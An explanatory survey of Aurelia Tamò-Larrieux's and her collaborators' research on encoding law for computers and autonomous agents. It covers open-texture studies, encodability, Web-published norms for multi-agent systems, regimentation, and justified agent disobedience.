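# Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux on building legal compliance into autonomous AI agents

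## The research programme and the terms it uses

Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux is an associate professor of law at the University of Lausanne in Switzerland. She studies how to write legal rules in a form that a computer can apply, and how doing so changes the law. Her work is relevant to autonomous agents, meaning software that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. An agent that buys goods, opens doors or records visitors will eventually do something that a legal rule covers, often with nobody watching. One remedy is to build the rule into the software. Tamò-Larrieux has worked on this for several years, though mostly for regulation in general and only partly for agents.

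She leads a group at Lausanne that works on access to justice, platform regulation and legal automation. The Legal Design & Code Lab's *Researchers* page lists her own subjects as privacy, data protection, transparency of automated decisions, encoded regulation and trust in automation. She also teaches a course on law and computation to engineers at EPFL, the neighbouring technical university, according to her CPDP conference biography, *Aurelia Tamo-Larrieux*.

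Tamò-Larrieux regularly writes with Simon Mayer and Clement Guitton, neither of whom is a law professor. Both work at the University of St. Gallen. Mayer holds a chair in computer science and previously worked for Siemens in Berkeley. Guitton is a postdoctoral researcher with degrees in telecommunication engineering, international affairs and finance, and once worked in counter-espionage. The preface to their joint book, *AI and Law* (Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer, 2025), describes what each contributed. She contributed the two-way relation between law and automation, in which law can demand that a process be automatic and automation can serve the goals of a law. Guitton asked how encoded law affects policymaking and whether the public would accept it. Mayer contributed his experience with increasingly autonomous machines that share rooms and streets with people.

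### From privacy by design to encoded regulation

Tamò-Larrieux came to the subject through privacy law. In the 1990s, the Canadian privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian popularised privacy by design, the idea that engineers should protect personal data through the way they build a system. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made this a binding duty. Article 25 requires companies that decide why and how personal data is processed to take technical and organisational measures to follow the regulation's principles, under which processing must be fair, transparent and limited to what its purpose needs. The article leaves the choice of measures to the company.

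Tamò-Larrieux's first book, *Designing for Privacy and its Legal Framework* (2018), addressed that gap. It analysed how regulation delegates the technical side of data protection to developers, focusing on the Internet of Things (everyday objects that sense and transmit data). The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman condensed the legal requirements into eight commands for developers: minimise, hide, separate, aggregate, inform, control, enforce and demonstrate. These are still rather general, as *AI and Law* acknowledges, and a developer has to decide what "minimise" means for a particular product. The product then implements that decision but does not contain the legal rule itself.

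Under the GDPR, the age below which a child needs a parent's consent differs between member states. It is 16 in Germany and 13 in Belgium, so manufacturers have had to customise their products by hand for each market. In *Towards Privacy-Friendly Smart Products* (2021), García, Zihlmann and colleagues, including Mayer and Tamò-Larrieux, explored a toy robot that enforces parts of European data protection law in its firmware, the software that the manufacturer installs in the device. The robot determines which country it is in, looks up the age threshold there and changes its behaviour to match. If a family with a fourteen-year-old drove from Cologne to Liège, the robot would stop requiring the parents' consent once it was in Belgium.

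The robot stores the rule and a way of telling which version applies. This is a simple case, because age is a number and location data are easy to obtain, though checking that a consenting adult really is the parent is much harder. The robot does not need to be an autonomous agent for any of this to work. It matters for the later research because it moved part of the work of compliance from the developer to the running device.

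The joint publications on encoded regulation followed within a year. In *A Typology of Automatically Processable Regulation*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2022) proposed comparing projects by their aim, their conflicts of interest and the part computers play in them. Maastricht University, where Tamò-Larrieux was an assistant professor before she moved to Lausanne, then lists an article on the "machine capacity of judgment" with Mayer and Andrei Ciortea (2022), a survey of the problems raised by automated legal systems (2023) and the short article *Pervasive Computational Law* (2023). It also lists three papers from 2024, on measuring how readily a regulation can be encoded, on open texture (the indeterminacy of legal terms such as "reasonable") and on responsible practice. *AI and Law* brought this work together for a wider readership in 2025.

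### The vocabulary, in one building

Much of this research borrows its terms from computer science. They can be explained with one example, an office building in which the radiators, blinds, door locks, lights and meeting-room cameras are all connected.

Ordinary building automation follows a timetable, with the heating on at seven and off at six. An autonomous agent instead receives a goal, such as keeping rooms comfortable with as little energy as possible, and chooses how to achieve it. It may turn up a radiator or raise the blinds to let in sunlight. Adding a second agent for security and a third to allocate meeting rooms makes the building a multi-agent system, in which several agents act in a shared environment and affect one another. If the security agent lowers the blinds to hide new laptops, the heating agent's plan to use sunlight fails, although neither agent has malfunctioned.

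The agents must be able to operate devices from a dozen manufacturers, and the Web of Things is one way to make this possible. Each device gets a Web address and a standard description of what it can measure and which commands it accepts, so software can find and use it much as a browser finds and uses a page. Hypermedia makes browsing possible by including in each page links to other pages and buttons for the actions it offers. In a hypermedia multi-agent system, the Web is the agents' environment, and they discover what they can do by following links. An agent might start at the building's page, move to the third floor and then to a meeting room, and find a camera there with the command that switches it off. When an electrician installs a new lamp and links it to the room, the agents can use it without anyone reprogramming them.

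A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) divides norms into parts, including an addressee, activation conditions and sanctions. In the building, a norm might forbid an agent that controls cameras (the addressee) from recording in the meeting rooms after seven in the evening (the condition), and remove its access to the cameras if it does (the sanction). Norms can be a building manager's house rules as well as laws. An agent can break a norm, but it cannot get around a physical limit such as a camera having no power.

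*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) distinguishes implicit norms, which reside inside the agents, from explicit norms, which others can refer to. If the camera rule exists only in the security agent's code, an outsider can see that the agent does not record in the evening but cannot tell whether it is following a rule, and other agents cannot learn the rule. Explicit norms are also easier to revise, and norms on the Web will need revision because designers cannot anticipate every situation that an open, permanently running system will meet.

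The last term, automatically processable regulation (APR), is the research group's own. *Responsible Automatically Processable Regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) defines it as regulation that someone has deliberately expressed in a form that computers can process. Because the definition requires intention, on a strict reading a statute that a language model can read is not APR until somebody prepares it for that use.

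APR and norms for agents only partly overlap. The camera rule is APR if it puts a data protection statute into code, but it would be an agent norm even if the manager had made it up. Most of the APR that the group has studied involves no autonomous agent. For example, residents filled in forms on the French website Mes Aides to find out which social benefits they could claim under more than thirty schemes. The site drew 2.3 million connections in 2019. Applying findings about such systems to agents requires a further argument, because a person who gets a strange answer from a website can ignore it or telephone the benefits office, while an agent may act on it.

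### Duties for builders and rules for agents

"Making agents comply with the law" can mean two things. A legislature can impose duties on the people who build, sell and operate agents, or an engineer can give the agent itself rules to act on. The toy robot involves both. Article 25 of the GDPR binds the toymaker, and an authority can fine the toymaker but not the robot. The age threshold in the firmware steers the robot's behaviour.

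A company can do one job well and the other badly. It might complete every risk assessment the law demands and still ship a building agent with no instruction about cameras, or it might install a strict camera rule that no statute requires. The literature tends to focus on one job or the other. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) covers the duties of providers. It sorts agent deployments into nine categories and maps concrete actions to the European rules they trigger, from the GDPR to product liability. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) address the agent's own conduct. They are concerned with AI agents that match human experts at computer-based tasks, and so are far more capable than any agent in the office building. They propose that developers design these agents to obey the law. The agents would read the law in natural language, so nobody would have to encode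 it first.

The two jobs overlap when the law requires builders to give their agents rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), from a meeting of more than forty scholars, therefore distinguish the design from the mandate. They use "law-following AI" for both systems that refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means and the policy of requiring such systems in certain settings. Someone could favour the systems but oppose the policy, for instance because they think the technique is promising but too immature to require.

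Tamò-Larrieux has written on both sides of this distinction. Her 2018 book is about developers' duties and how developers can meet them. *AI and Law* examines how automation is changing the law rather than how law should regulate automation. This puts it closer to the second job, although its "rules for machines" are more often meant for a tax office than for an AI agent.

Agents are much more prominent in CompuLaw, a European research project led by the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, one of her co-authors on *Pervasive Computational Law*. According to *Computable Law*, the project's report on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, computations are now too fast, numerous and autonomous for people to monitor directly or to anticipate every illegal act, so law must become "an internal component of computational processes rather than only an external constraint". The project lists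 norms for developers, deployers and users separately from norms for the computations. It also planned prototype "autonomous legal agents" for self-driving vehicles and consumer markets.

The CompuLaw project calls the goal "law-abiding computations". One shared article is not enough reason to credit that phrase to Tamò-Larrieux. She and her co-authors state the aim more modestly in the preface to *AI and Law*, where they hope that automation could lead to products that "respect the prevailing regulation".

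### Only a subset of the law

*Pervasive Computational Law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2023) reviews the limits of computational law and traces them to the nature of law itself and the state of the technology. Guitton and Tamò-Larrieux wrote it with six colleagues, including Mayer, Sartor and Kevin Ashley, a leading figure in the study of AI and legal reasoning. They concluded that the work needs several disciplines and that only a subset of law should become APR. Even if a programmer can encode a rule in an agent, society may have reason to leave it to human judgment.

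The article is a four-page position paper and does not measure how large the subset is. The book *AI and Law* illustrates the difficulty with a provision that looks well suited to a computer. Under the Swiss Citizenship Act, a child is Swiss from birth if the parents are married and either the father or the mother holds Swiss citizenship. The book turns this into a logical formula: if x is a child, y and z are the parents of x, y and z are married, and y or z is Swiss, then x is Swiss from birth. When the book translates the formula back into English, the words "father" and "mother" are missing. The formula grants citizenship to a child with two married mothers, one of them Swiss, whereas a strict reader of the statute might not. Whoever wrote the formula has therefore decided a contested legal question, possibly without noticing it.

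The word "child" causes a second difficulty. The book's sample program defines a child as a person under 18, and the authors remark that this threshold might be open to dispute. Arguably, there should be no age threshold at all, because "child" in a provision about descent most naturally means somebody's son or daughter of any age. Under the program's definition, a forty-year-old with married Swiss parents would fail the test for having been Swiss from birth. The printed code hides this problem because it refers to the age check without running it, so everyone passes. Catching both the legal mistake and the programming mistake would take someone who knows both fields.

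Technology also imposes limits. In ordinary logic, adding premises never overturns a proven conclusion, but legal conclusions often change when premises are added, because a special rule can displace a general rule and an amendment can displace both. Programmers have logics that handle exceptions, but somebody must still find the exceptions, encode them and keep the encoding current as legislatures and courts change the law. For an agent in the office building, this work would have to continue for as long as the agent runs.

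## Deciding which legal rules can be encoded

If only some legal rules should become code, someone has to choose them, considering both how each rule is worded and how people will use the code. An eligibility rule that does little harm in a benefits calculator could do a lot of harm in a system that stops payments automatically.

The 2022 typology by Guitton and colleagues classifies uses of encoded law along three dimensions. The first is a project's primary aim, which is either to make the law more accessible, so that people can find out how it applies to them, or to make legal work more efficient. The second is how the interests of those who pay for, build and use a system may diverge. The third is the degree of mediation by computers, which ranges from a tool that helps a person read the law to a system that decides alone.

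New Zealand's rates rebate is fairly easy to classify. It refunds homeowners up to NZ$620 a year of their local property taxes ("rates"), and too few people claim it. According to a 2018 New Zealand Government report, a mixed team spent three weeks writing parts of the scheme as legislation and software in parallel. A tool based on such rules counts as an accessibility project because it tells people whether they qualify. Interests could diverge somewhat, since local councils handle the applications and may not welcome more of them. The computer has a modest role because its answer is not binding and an official still decides each claim. If the government used the same rules to recover overpayments automatically, the project would score very differently on all three dimensions.

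The research group later scored ten real projects for their exposure to 21 possible problems, such as opaque code or unclear responsibility. Projects aimed at efficiency had significantly more problems than those aimed at accessibility. The sample was small, and the researchers themselves judged each problem as a yes or no. The result is a reason to be careful with efficiency projects, but a sponsor cannot use it to determine how risky a particular one is.

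### Words that competent readers apply differently

The wording of the law is harder to assess. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, contrast a speed limit of 100 km/h with a duty to drive safely. A computer can apply the limit if it knows the car's speed, but safe driving depends on the rain, the traffic and what a court would expect of a driver in those conditions. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined "open texture" in 1945 for terms that remain porous even with a better definition. The article uses it more broadly, to include ambiguity, vagueness, missing detail and contested values such as justice, because all of these make the law harder to encode.

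Legislatures often want open terms. A vague clause lets parties that disagree pass a law anyway and leave the dispute to the courts. It can also cover situations that nobody could list in advance.

Even plain words can lead to disputes. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court decided that a driver who unbuckled a seat belt at a red light and then buckled it again had done so "while driving". In Texas, a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant got a ticket for using a lane reserved for cars with at least two people in them. The lane rule hadn't changed, but the US Supreme Court had just overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and she argued that her unborn child now counted as a passenger.

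To capture such shifts, the article models open texture as a lever. The lever's position shows how open a term is at a given moment, which the authors call its Open-Texture Value. Three kinds of force act on it:

- Internal forces come from the word itself. "Periodically" is open, but a drafter could make it precise fairly easily, whereas "justice" has many more facets.
- External forces come from people and institutions. A litigant can challenge an accepted meaning, and a court or agency can settle one.
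- Lateral forces move the fulcrum, so that the same push has more or less effect. They reflect how much a society cares about the subject and whether a court sees merit in the challenge.

A term that looks closed, such as "must not turn right", can become open. If a driver turns right in a medical emergency and contests the fine, the term is open while the case is pending, and the judgment may leave it anywhere on the scale. The model has no units for the forces and cannot predict when a challenge will come. But it gives developers another reason to keep their encoding current, because a judgment in someone else's case can suddenly make a correctly encoded rule wrong.

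### How far readers agreed

The authors tested only the internal forces, by asking whether legally trained readers would flag the same words. They used four European texts totalling more than 53,000 words: the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive (its counterpart for police work), the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. They chose these texts because they expected them to contain many open terms.

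Twenty law students from Maastricht University worked in ten pairs, and each pair received roughly 5,000 words. In the first round, the students worked alone and flagged a word if it met at least one of four criteria: it is associated with more than one quantity (like "periodically"), has a broad spectrum of meanings ("appropriate"), has no agreed definition ("terrorism"), or is value-laden ("liberty"). They scored each flagged word from 1 (slightly open) to 5 (very open). In the second round, students saw the words that only their partner had flagged and decided which to add.

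The authors measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. Suppose two readers, Anna and Ben, go through 100 terms. Both flag 30, both pass over 55, Anna alone flags 8, and Ben alone flags 7. They agree on 85 of the 100 terms, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Anna flags 38 terms in total and Ben 37. If they flagged that many at random, they would be expected to both flag 0.38 × 0.37 = 0.14 of the terms and both pass over 0.62 × 0.63 = 0.39, for a chance agreement of 0.53. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

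The real pairs averaged only 0.24 when they worked alone. After the second round, they averaged 0.70, with a median of 0.76. The article's abstract highlights the 0.70 average, which comes from students who had seen each other's answers.

To check whether students had simply approved whatever their partners wrote, the authors compared the reasons for flagging words in the first and second rounds. The reasons barely changed. The "broad spectrum of meanings" question accounted for 34.8% of them in the first round and 35.6% in the second. This makes careless copying less likely, but a student could still have thought hard about a suggestion and accepted a word she would never have flagged herself.

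The authors also defend the second round on practical grounds, because people encode laws in teams and discuss their differences. That is reasonable for planning a project, but the first round is a better guide to whether an outsider will dispute a rule, since an opposing lawyer will not have taken part in the team's discussions. The authors acknowledge that one person's doubt could be enough to start a lawsuit. If they had kept every word that any student flagged in the first round, their list would have had 761 words instead of the 106 on which partners agreed, and the share of GDPR clauses containing an open term would have risen from 48% to 74.8%.

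The students agreed less on how open a word was. When both partners had flagged a word, their scores differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and nearly 1.3 in the second. The authors consider these differences small, but two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would differ by 1.6 on average, so the scores are a weak basis for ranking terms by difficulty.

### Four readers or twenty-four

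Before the main experiment, two other law students and two of the authors had compiled a list of 198 open terms from the same laws. The twenty students' final list had 465. The authors then searched the four laws for the terms on each list and marked every clause that contained one.

| Law | Clauses flagged, four readers' list | Clauses flagged, twenty students' list | Kappa between the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
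| GDPR | 61% | 65% | 0.76 |
| Law Enforcement Directive | 63% | 68% | 0.77 |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | 70% | 74% | 0.83 |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 41% | 54% | 0.60 |

Overall, the short list flagged 59.9% of clauses and the long list 65.9%, with a kappa of 0.747 between them. The authors conclude that twenty more readers add little if the aim is only to find the clauses that will cause trouble. A small group costs less, but this one was not typical. Half its members were researchers developing the theory, and it revised its list over five rounds. The method also makes agreement more likely, because both lists include "appropriate", "right" and "personal data", and a search for those three terms alone would flag a large part of the GDPR.

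The Convention ranked lowest, although the authors had expected it to contain many open terms too. This is probably because more than half of its articles deal with the organisation and procedure of the European Court of Human Rights.

Some of the flagged clauses are less of an obstacle than the percentages suggest. The GDPR gives companies one month to answer a person's request for their data, and "month" counts as open because a month can have between 28 and 31 days. A 1971 EU regulation sets out how to count that month, but the students were told to treat a term as open if its definition was in another law. The authors say that a real project would also have to look at other laws and court decisions, and would need specialists in the field concerned. They also note that there is no correct list to compare theirs with, so nobody can say whether they flagged too much or too little.

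Even if lawyers agreed perfectly on which terms are open, a programmer might not know what value to encode. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company that suffers a data breach to notify the authority "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The 72 hours are easy to encode, but "undue delay", "feasible" and "unlikely to result in a risk" are all on the students' list. Two lawyers who agree that "undue delay" is open would have a kappa of 1, even if one would allow a company an hour and the other a day.

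### Choosing rules that are worth the effort

A sponsor wants to know how much of a law is suitable for encoding before paying anyone to encode it. The surest way to find out is to try, so it helps to have a proxy, an indirect measure that is easier to obtain. *A Proxy for Assessing the Automatic Encodability of Regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), which Tamò-Larrieux co-authored, addresses this problem. A single score for a whole law can mislead, however, because a law might consist almost entirely of plain clauses and still depend on one open-ended clause that decides who falls under it.

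A rule can also be easy to encode and not worth encoding. The New Zealand Government report lists five features that make a machine-readable version valuable, and *AI and Law* gives the same five as tests:

- The rule involves a calculation.
- It needs factual information to determine who is eligible or covered.
- It sets out a process that people use repeatedly.
- It prescribes a compliance process, such as the 14 steps before raw milk can be certified as fit to drink.
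- It prescribes a process that can be delivered digitally.

A provision that sets up a public body fails these tests, because it takes effect once and nobody needs to run it again.

The tests barely address open texture. New Zealand's Holidays Act passes several of them, since employers have to calculate paid leave for every employee. The Act entitles employees to four weeks of leave a year, but this is based on a standard working week. For someone with irregular shifts, it isn't obvious what counts as a week, so the employer and employee have to agree on a definition.

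A rule that is suitable for encoding can still be coded incorrectly. In the New Zealand team's sample program for the rates rebate, a retirement-village resident must have a residential unit in the village to qualify. The program sets the variable for having a unit to "false" and then requires it to be true, so no resident could qualify. The team presented the code as a very simple proof of concept, but it had also said that its method of drafting law and code together eliminated translation errors.

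Language models now do much of the drafting. Zin, Wehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, used one to turn Article 6 of the GDPR into if-then rules and then into code, which legal experts checked and refined. According to *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), recent models extract structured information from complex regulations much more reliably than earlier ones, which needed extensive checking by experts. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), from Tamò-Larrieux's group, proposed using language models for the job that the Maastricht students did by hand.

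Faster drafting does not remove the open terms. Article 6 lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" unless the interests of the person concerned override them. That rule is easy to write in if-then form, but someone still has to decide whether a shop's interest in preventing theft outweighs a customer's interest in not being filmed. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* therefore aims to give regulation more structure without trying to formalise all of it.

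### The objection that code fixes contested meaning

The legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt, Laurence Diver and Jennifer Cobbe argue that encoding open-textured norms is inherently problematic, even when the difficult words can be identified. Hildebrandt considers vague terms useful because they let the law respond as circumstances and social norms change. To encode them fully, a programmer would have to foresee every future situation. Cobbe adds that applying the law changes the society it regulates, and that code reflects its designers' idea of what society should aim for.

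The argument also concerns people's power to contest the law, which COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project on computational law, traces to the open texture of legal concepts. A person who faces an unfavourable reading of "reasonable" can propose another. If a programmer has replaced "reasonable" with a number, the person can dispute only whether the computer measured correctly, unless some procedure lets them challenge the number.

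Tamò-Larrieux and her co-authors accept much of this. Guitton and colleagues repeat in their introduction that encoding such norms is inherently problematic, and they call the criticisms of encoded regulation often valid. They describe their own statistics as "sobering" because most clauses contain open terms. But they treat the objection as a matter of degree. They think the critics have not shown how much of the law is affected, and that counting open clauses helps to find out.

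The lever model weakens this reply. If an emergency can make even "must not turn right" open to interpretation, counting the terms that are open today won't show which clear rules someone will contest next year. The authors say that almost every legal term is arguably open. Even so, police forces apply speed limits every day, and drivers rarely dispute what "100" means. The critics are right that no rule is permanently safe to encode, but this is a much weaker objection to encoding a speed limit than to encoding a duty to drive safely.

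For the terms in between, the group recommends making the interpretation visible. *Responsible Automatically Processable Regulation* gives the example of a rule that a driver may overtake only if there is a suitable gap ahead. Code that applies this rule automatically needs a gap size for each speed and type of weather, and a programmer without guidance will improvise one. The group wants several people with different backgrounds to mark the vague parts independently and write down their own readings. They then agree on a common version in a controlled language, a restricted form of ordinary language that suits both laypeople and computers. If they cannot agree, the system should include all the proposed readings and tell users that there is more than one. The system can also pass uncertain cases to a human operator.

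These measures partly address the objection, because people can challenge a documented interpretation more easily than a hidden one. They help less with an autonomous agent such as a self-driving car, which has no time to consult an operator before deciding whether to overtake.

One response is to encode less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which is about AI agents, cites Australian commentators who hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. It proposes keeping the full legal text and attaching code only to the provisions that someone has encoded. (O'Keefe and colleagues would instead have the agent read the text.) In the office building, the ban on recording after seven could be encoded straight away, but a duty to keep footage no longer than necessary would stay as text until somebody took responsibility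 for setting a maximum number of days.

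## Giving agents rules they can find and apply

Once someone has encoded a rule, the agents it covers still need access to it. A developer can copy the rule into every agent, or whoever runs a building or service can publish it on the Web for agents to find. Simon Mayer works on the Web approach with Andrei Ciortea, a computer scientist at St. Gallen.

### Following links from a device to its rules

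Ciortea, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Interaction Affordances*, describe agents that can arrive in an unfamiliar place and start working there with nothing but one Web address. In the office building, an agent that wants to stop a camera would proceed as follows:

1. It follows links from the building's page to the camera and opens the camera's standard description, called a Thing Description.
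2. It picks a command that serves its goal. The paper calls such an offer an interaction affordance, and the description includes the exact request to send.
3. It follows a further link from the camera to any policies that apply there, and checks whether they forbid, permit or require the action.
4. It sends the request, or looks for another way to reach its goal.

Developers still have to build some knowledge into the agent. Ciortea, Boissier and Ricci use a light bulb to show how much in *Engineering World-Wide Multi-Agent Systems with Hypermedia*. The agent should come with the Web's basic protocol and a general vocabulary for lamps, but it should discover the particular bulb's address and the request that turns it on. If a developer writes one manufacturer's data format into the agent, someone will have to write more code for every other manufacturer. The authors treat policies and norms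 the same way, so anything an agent needs to know that the Web can hold should be on the Web. They accept that this makes agents harder to program.

Mayer, Ciortea and their colleagues had a working prototype of part of this, built at Siemens. Two robots and a human worker assembled wooden stools, and engineers could switch from three legs to four, or add felt pads, without rebuilding the production line. They did this by deploying a new specification while the system was running, and the agents then took on new obligations. The worker's obligations appeared as text in an augmented-reality headset, and the worker reported completing them by voice.

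The prototype shows that agents can pick up new duties at run time, but these were duties to make stools and did not require interpreting a statute. The 2019 paper presents machine-readable norms as an unsolved challenge and points to a modest precedent in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website search engines' crawlers should skip. Four years later, before agents built on language models were common, Danai Vachtsevanou, also at St. Gallen, wrote that agents still could not reason about the policies and norms that apply to their actions on the Web. Her statement appears in *Agents on the Web*, the report by Boissier, Ciortea and colleagues on a February 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings.

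### When the rules change or the agent moves

At the 2023 seminar, a working group that included Ciortea but not Mayer compared several places to keep the rules. Its example was organ donation in Spain. One hospital's agent asks for an organ, other hospitals' agents offer donors, and the first agent accepts or rejects each offer.

If developers build the rules into the agents and certify them in advance, no authority has to watch the negotiations, but changing a rule may mean modifying every agent at the same time. If the authority publishes the rules on a server instead, it can change them at any time, and agents can fetch the current version periodically. It still doesn't know who complies. To find out, it could require a fresh certificate for every decision and refuse one to an agent that breaks the rules. It could also route all messages through its own server, which could turn an improper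 acceptance into a rejection. The more control the authority has, the more it needs to see of what the hospitals are doing.

The group also considered making the authority itself an agent. A hospital that did not receive an organ in time could then question the authority's decision, and the dispute might lead to a change in the rules.

If the rules were published, changing the camera rule for the office building would take one edit. An agent that fetched the rules every night could still act on the old version for most of a day, so Ciortea, Boissier and Ricci recommend letting agents subscribe to changes in relevant resources. Publishing also helps agents that work in several countries. An agent managing cameras in Cologne and Liège could follow each camera's link to the local rule instead of storing a list of national laws.

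Someone must still attach the right rule to each camera, and two countries' laws may cover the same footage. In *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues list conflicts between jurisdictions among the problems researchers need to address.

The rules also need a common format. The main candidate is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a Web standard for permissions, prohibitions and duties that began as a way to license digital content. An ODRL policy can, for example, limit someone's use of a file to ten hours. But a programmer still has to connect the standard's general term for metered time to whatever a particular system records. ODRL has no terms of its own for legal concepts such as the purpose of processing personal data, so researchers combine it with a separate privacy vocabulary. The meaning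 of ODRL policies is also only partly defined in formal terms, so two programs could interpret the same policy differently.

Translating a law into machine-readable form involves interpreting it, so the 2025 working group on policy languages suggested that a legislature could publish the machine-readable version itself, as an annex to the statute. Passing the automatic check would then count as official recognition of compliance. This would settle whose interpretation the agents follow, though the legislature could make encoding errors too.

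### Rules that agents can break

The building manager must also decide what happens when an agent tries to break a rule. Regimentation means building the system so that the agent cannot break it. For example, a timer can regiment the ban on evening recording by cutting the camera's power at seven. In an early design for the organ-donation system, "governor" agents likewise prevented the hospitals' agents from taking forbidden actions.

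Regimentation prevents the harm, so nobody has to detect or repair it. At the 2025 seminar, Ken Satoh, a Japanese researcher on law and logic, described a planner that treats legal norms as hard constraints. It discards every plan that breaks one, then ranks the remaining plans by ethical norms, which it follows as far as possible.

The alternative is to leave agents able to break a rule and give them reasons not to. Ciortea and Mayer's 2019 paper takes this view of norms and describes two ways to enforce them. Other agents can stop trusting an offender, or an authority can monitor behaviour and impose sanctions. Both need reliable monitoring and usually come after the damage. They also work only if the sanction affects something the agent or its owner cares about.

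Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected at the 2023 seminar that blocking violations sacrifices autonomy, which he considers the main contribution of multi-agent research. He argued that if agents can only do what the system allows, conventional software would work just as well. Conventional software may be enough for some users, such as building managers.

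A more practical objection is that nobody can list every exception in advance. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that constraints can cover every situation only in small, controlled environments. They also warn that digital systems make it tempting to regiment people's behaviour, which can infringe their rights and make society less safe. Regimentation also prevents violations that could be evidence that a rule works badly.

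Their paper, presented at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, distinguishes four kinds of intentional violation. A driverless taxi might break a 50 km/h limit on an empty road. If it speeds only to arrive sooner, that is direct disobedience, and the authority should impose the fine and check whether its monitoring is good enough. If the taxi is carrying a passenger in a medical emergency, the authority should record the violation but waive the fine. A robot guide dog is similarly justified in backing away when its user tells it to cross on a green light if a car is running the red.

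The other two kinds are public. Activists practice civil disobedience when they post banned images of breastfeeding to change a platform's rules and accept being banned for it. The platform should apply the sanction but also log the protest as a reason to review the rule. An owner who has his car always speed to show that he can afford the fines is a troll. His case may be a reason to change the fines, but it isn't evidence of whether the speed limit is right.

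To tell these cases apart, the authority needs to know the agent's reasons as well as its speed. The proposed system first determines whether a norm applied and whether the agent broke it. It then checks the agent's justification against logs, sensor data and witness reports, and decides whether the enforcement policy allows a waiver. A violation stays on record even if the authority waives the sanction.

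The proposal is conceptual, and the authors chose not to test it on a toy system because they thought it would teach them little. They also assume that the authority makes no mistakes, and they leave the right to contest its decisions to future work. One gap is that if a taxi honestly mistakes a panic attack for a heart attack, and the evidence contradicts its justification for speeding, the system could treat it like a taxi that sped for convenience.

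### A 72-hour rule at 71 and 73 hours

The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of these researchers. Suppose the office building must delete a camera's footage after 72 hours unless the footage is necessary for an investigation. A programmer might write the norm like this:

```
for each recording r from the camera:
    if   age(r) > 72 hours
    and  not necessary_for_investigation(r)
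    then the storage agent must delete r
```

The programmer has already made one interpretive choice, because a recording's age can be counted from its start or its end. Once that choice is made, a computer can check the first condition without help, but it can check the second only if somebody has recorded a decision.

| Age of footage | Recorded decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 71 hours | None | No duty to delete yet |
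| 73 hours | Not necessary | The agent must delete |
| 73 hours | Necessary | The agent may keep the footage |
| 73 hours | None | The rule gives no answer |

The last row is the dangerous case. Many rule languages treat a statement as false if it cannot be proved, so the agent would delete the footage because nobody had looked at it. If the programmer chose the opposite default, the agent would keep all unreviewed footage, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

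The agent should therefore ask a person before the deadline. At 71 hours it has no duty to delete anything, but it has only an hour left to get an answer. On the Web, the page that holds the rule could link to the person responsible and to a form for the decision.

The manager could also replace "necessary" with something a computer can check, such as a police request with a case number. That would settle most cases automatically, but it would be a further, narrow interpretation of the word. If an employee reported a stolen laptop an hour ago and the police have not yet replied, the footage may well be necessary, but the agent would delete it.

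Regimenting the whole rule would make this worse. A storage system that overwrites everything at 72 hours cannot violate the duty to delete, but it also cannot apply the exception. A better use of regimentation would be to disable the delete command until a person has answered, and to set a deadline for the answer so that the data isn't kept permanently if nobody responds.

### Where the two lines of research meet

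Tamò-Larrieux studies problems like what "necessary" means, and who may decide it, with Guitton and Mayer. Mayer, Ciortea and their co-authors work on how to publish such a rule so that an agent can find it. The account of justified disobedience and most of the work on policy languages come from other researchers.

Dagstuhl's page for its seminar *Agents on the Web* lists the 2024 paper on a proxy for encodability among the results of the 2023 meeting, which connects encoded regulation to Web agents. Two of Tamò-Larrieux's co-authors on that paper, Mayer and Nicoletta Fornara, attended the meeting, but she is not on the list of participants. Fornara also helped organise the 2025 seminar and joined its group on policy languages.

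These two pieces of work do not yet add up to a working system. The encodability paper covers how to choose what to encode, and the obligations tested in the stool factory were unrelated to legislation. To join the two, someone would have to encode a real statute, publish it and test whether agents that found it behaved lawfully.

### Letting the agent read the law itself

Law-following AI would avoid most of this preparation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that many earlier legal scholars underrated AI by assuming that computers cannot reason about open-textured law in natural language. On their account, these scholars therefore imagined programmers hard-coding a few fixed rules before deployment. They cite, among others, Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero, who in 2014 described a clash between inflexible code and flexible law. O'Keefe and colleagues do not cite Tamò-Larrieux or Mayer here.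 Their criticism only partly applies to the Web approach, because rules on the Web can change after deployment, though somebody still has to formalise them.

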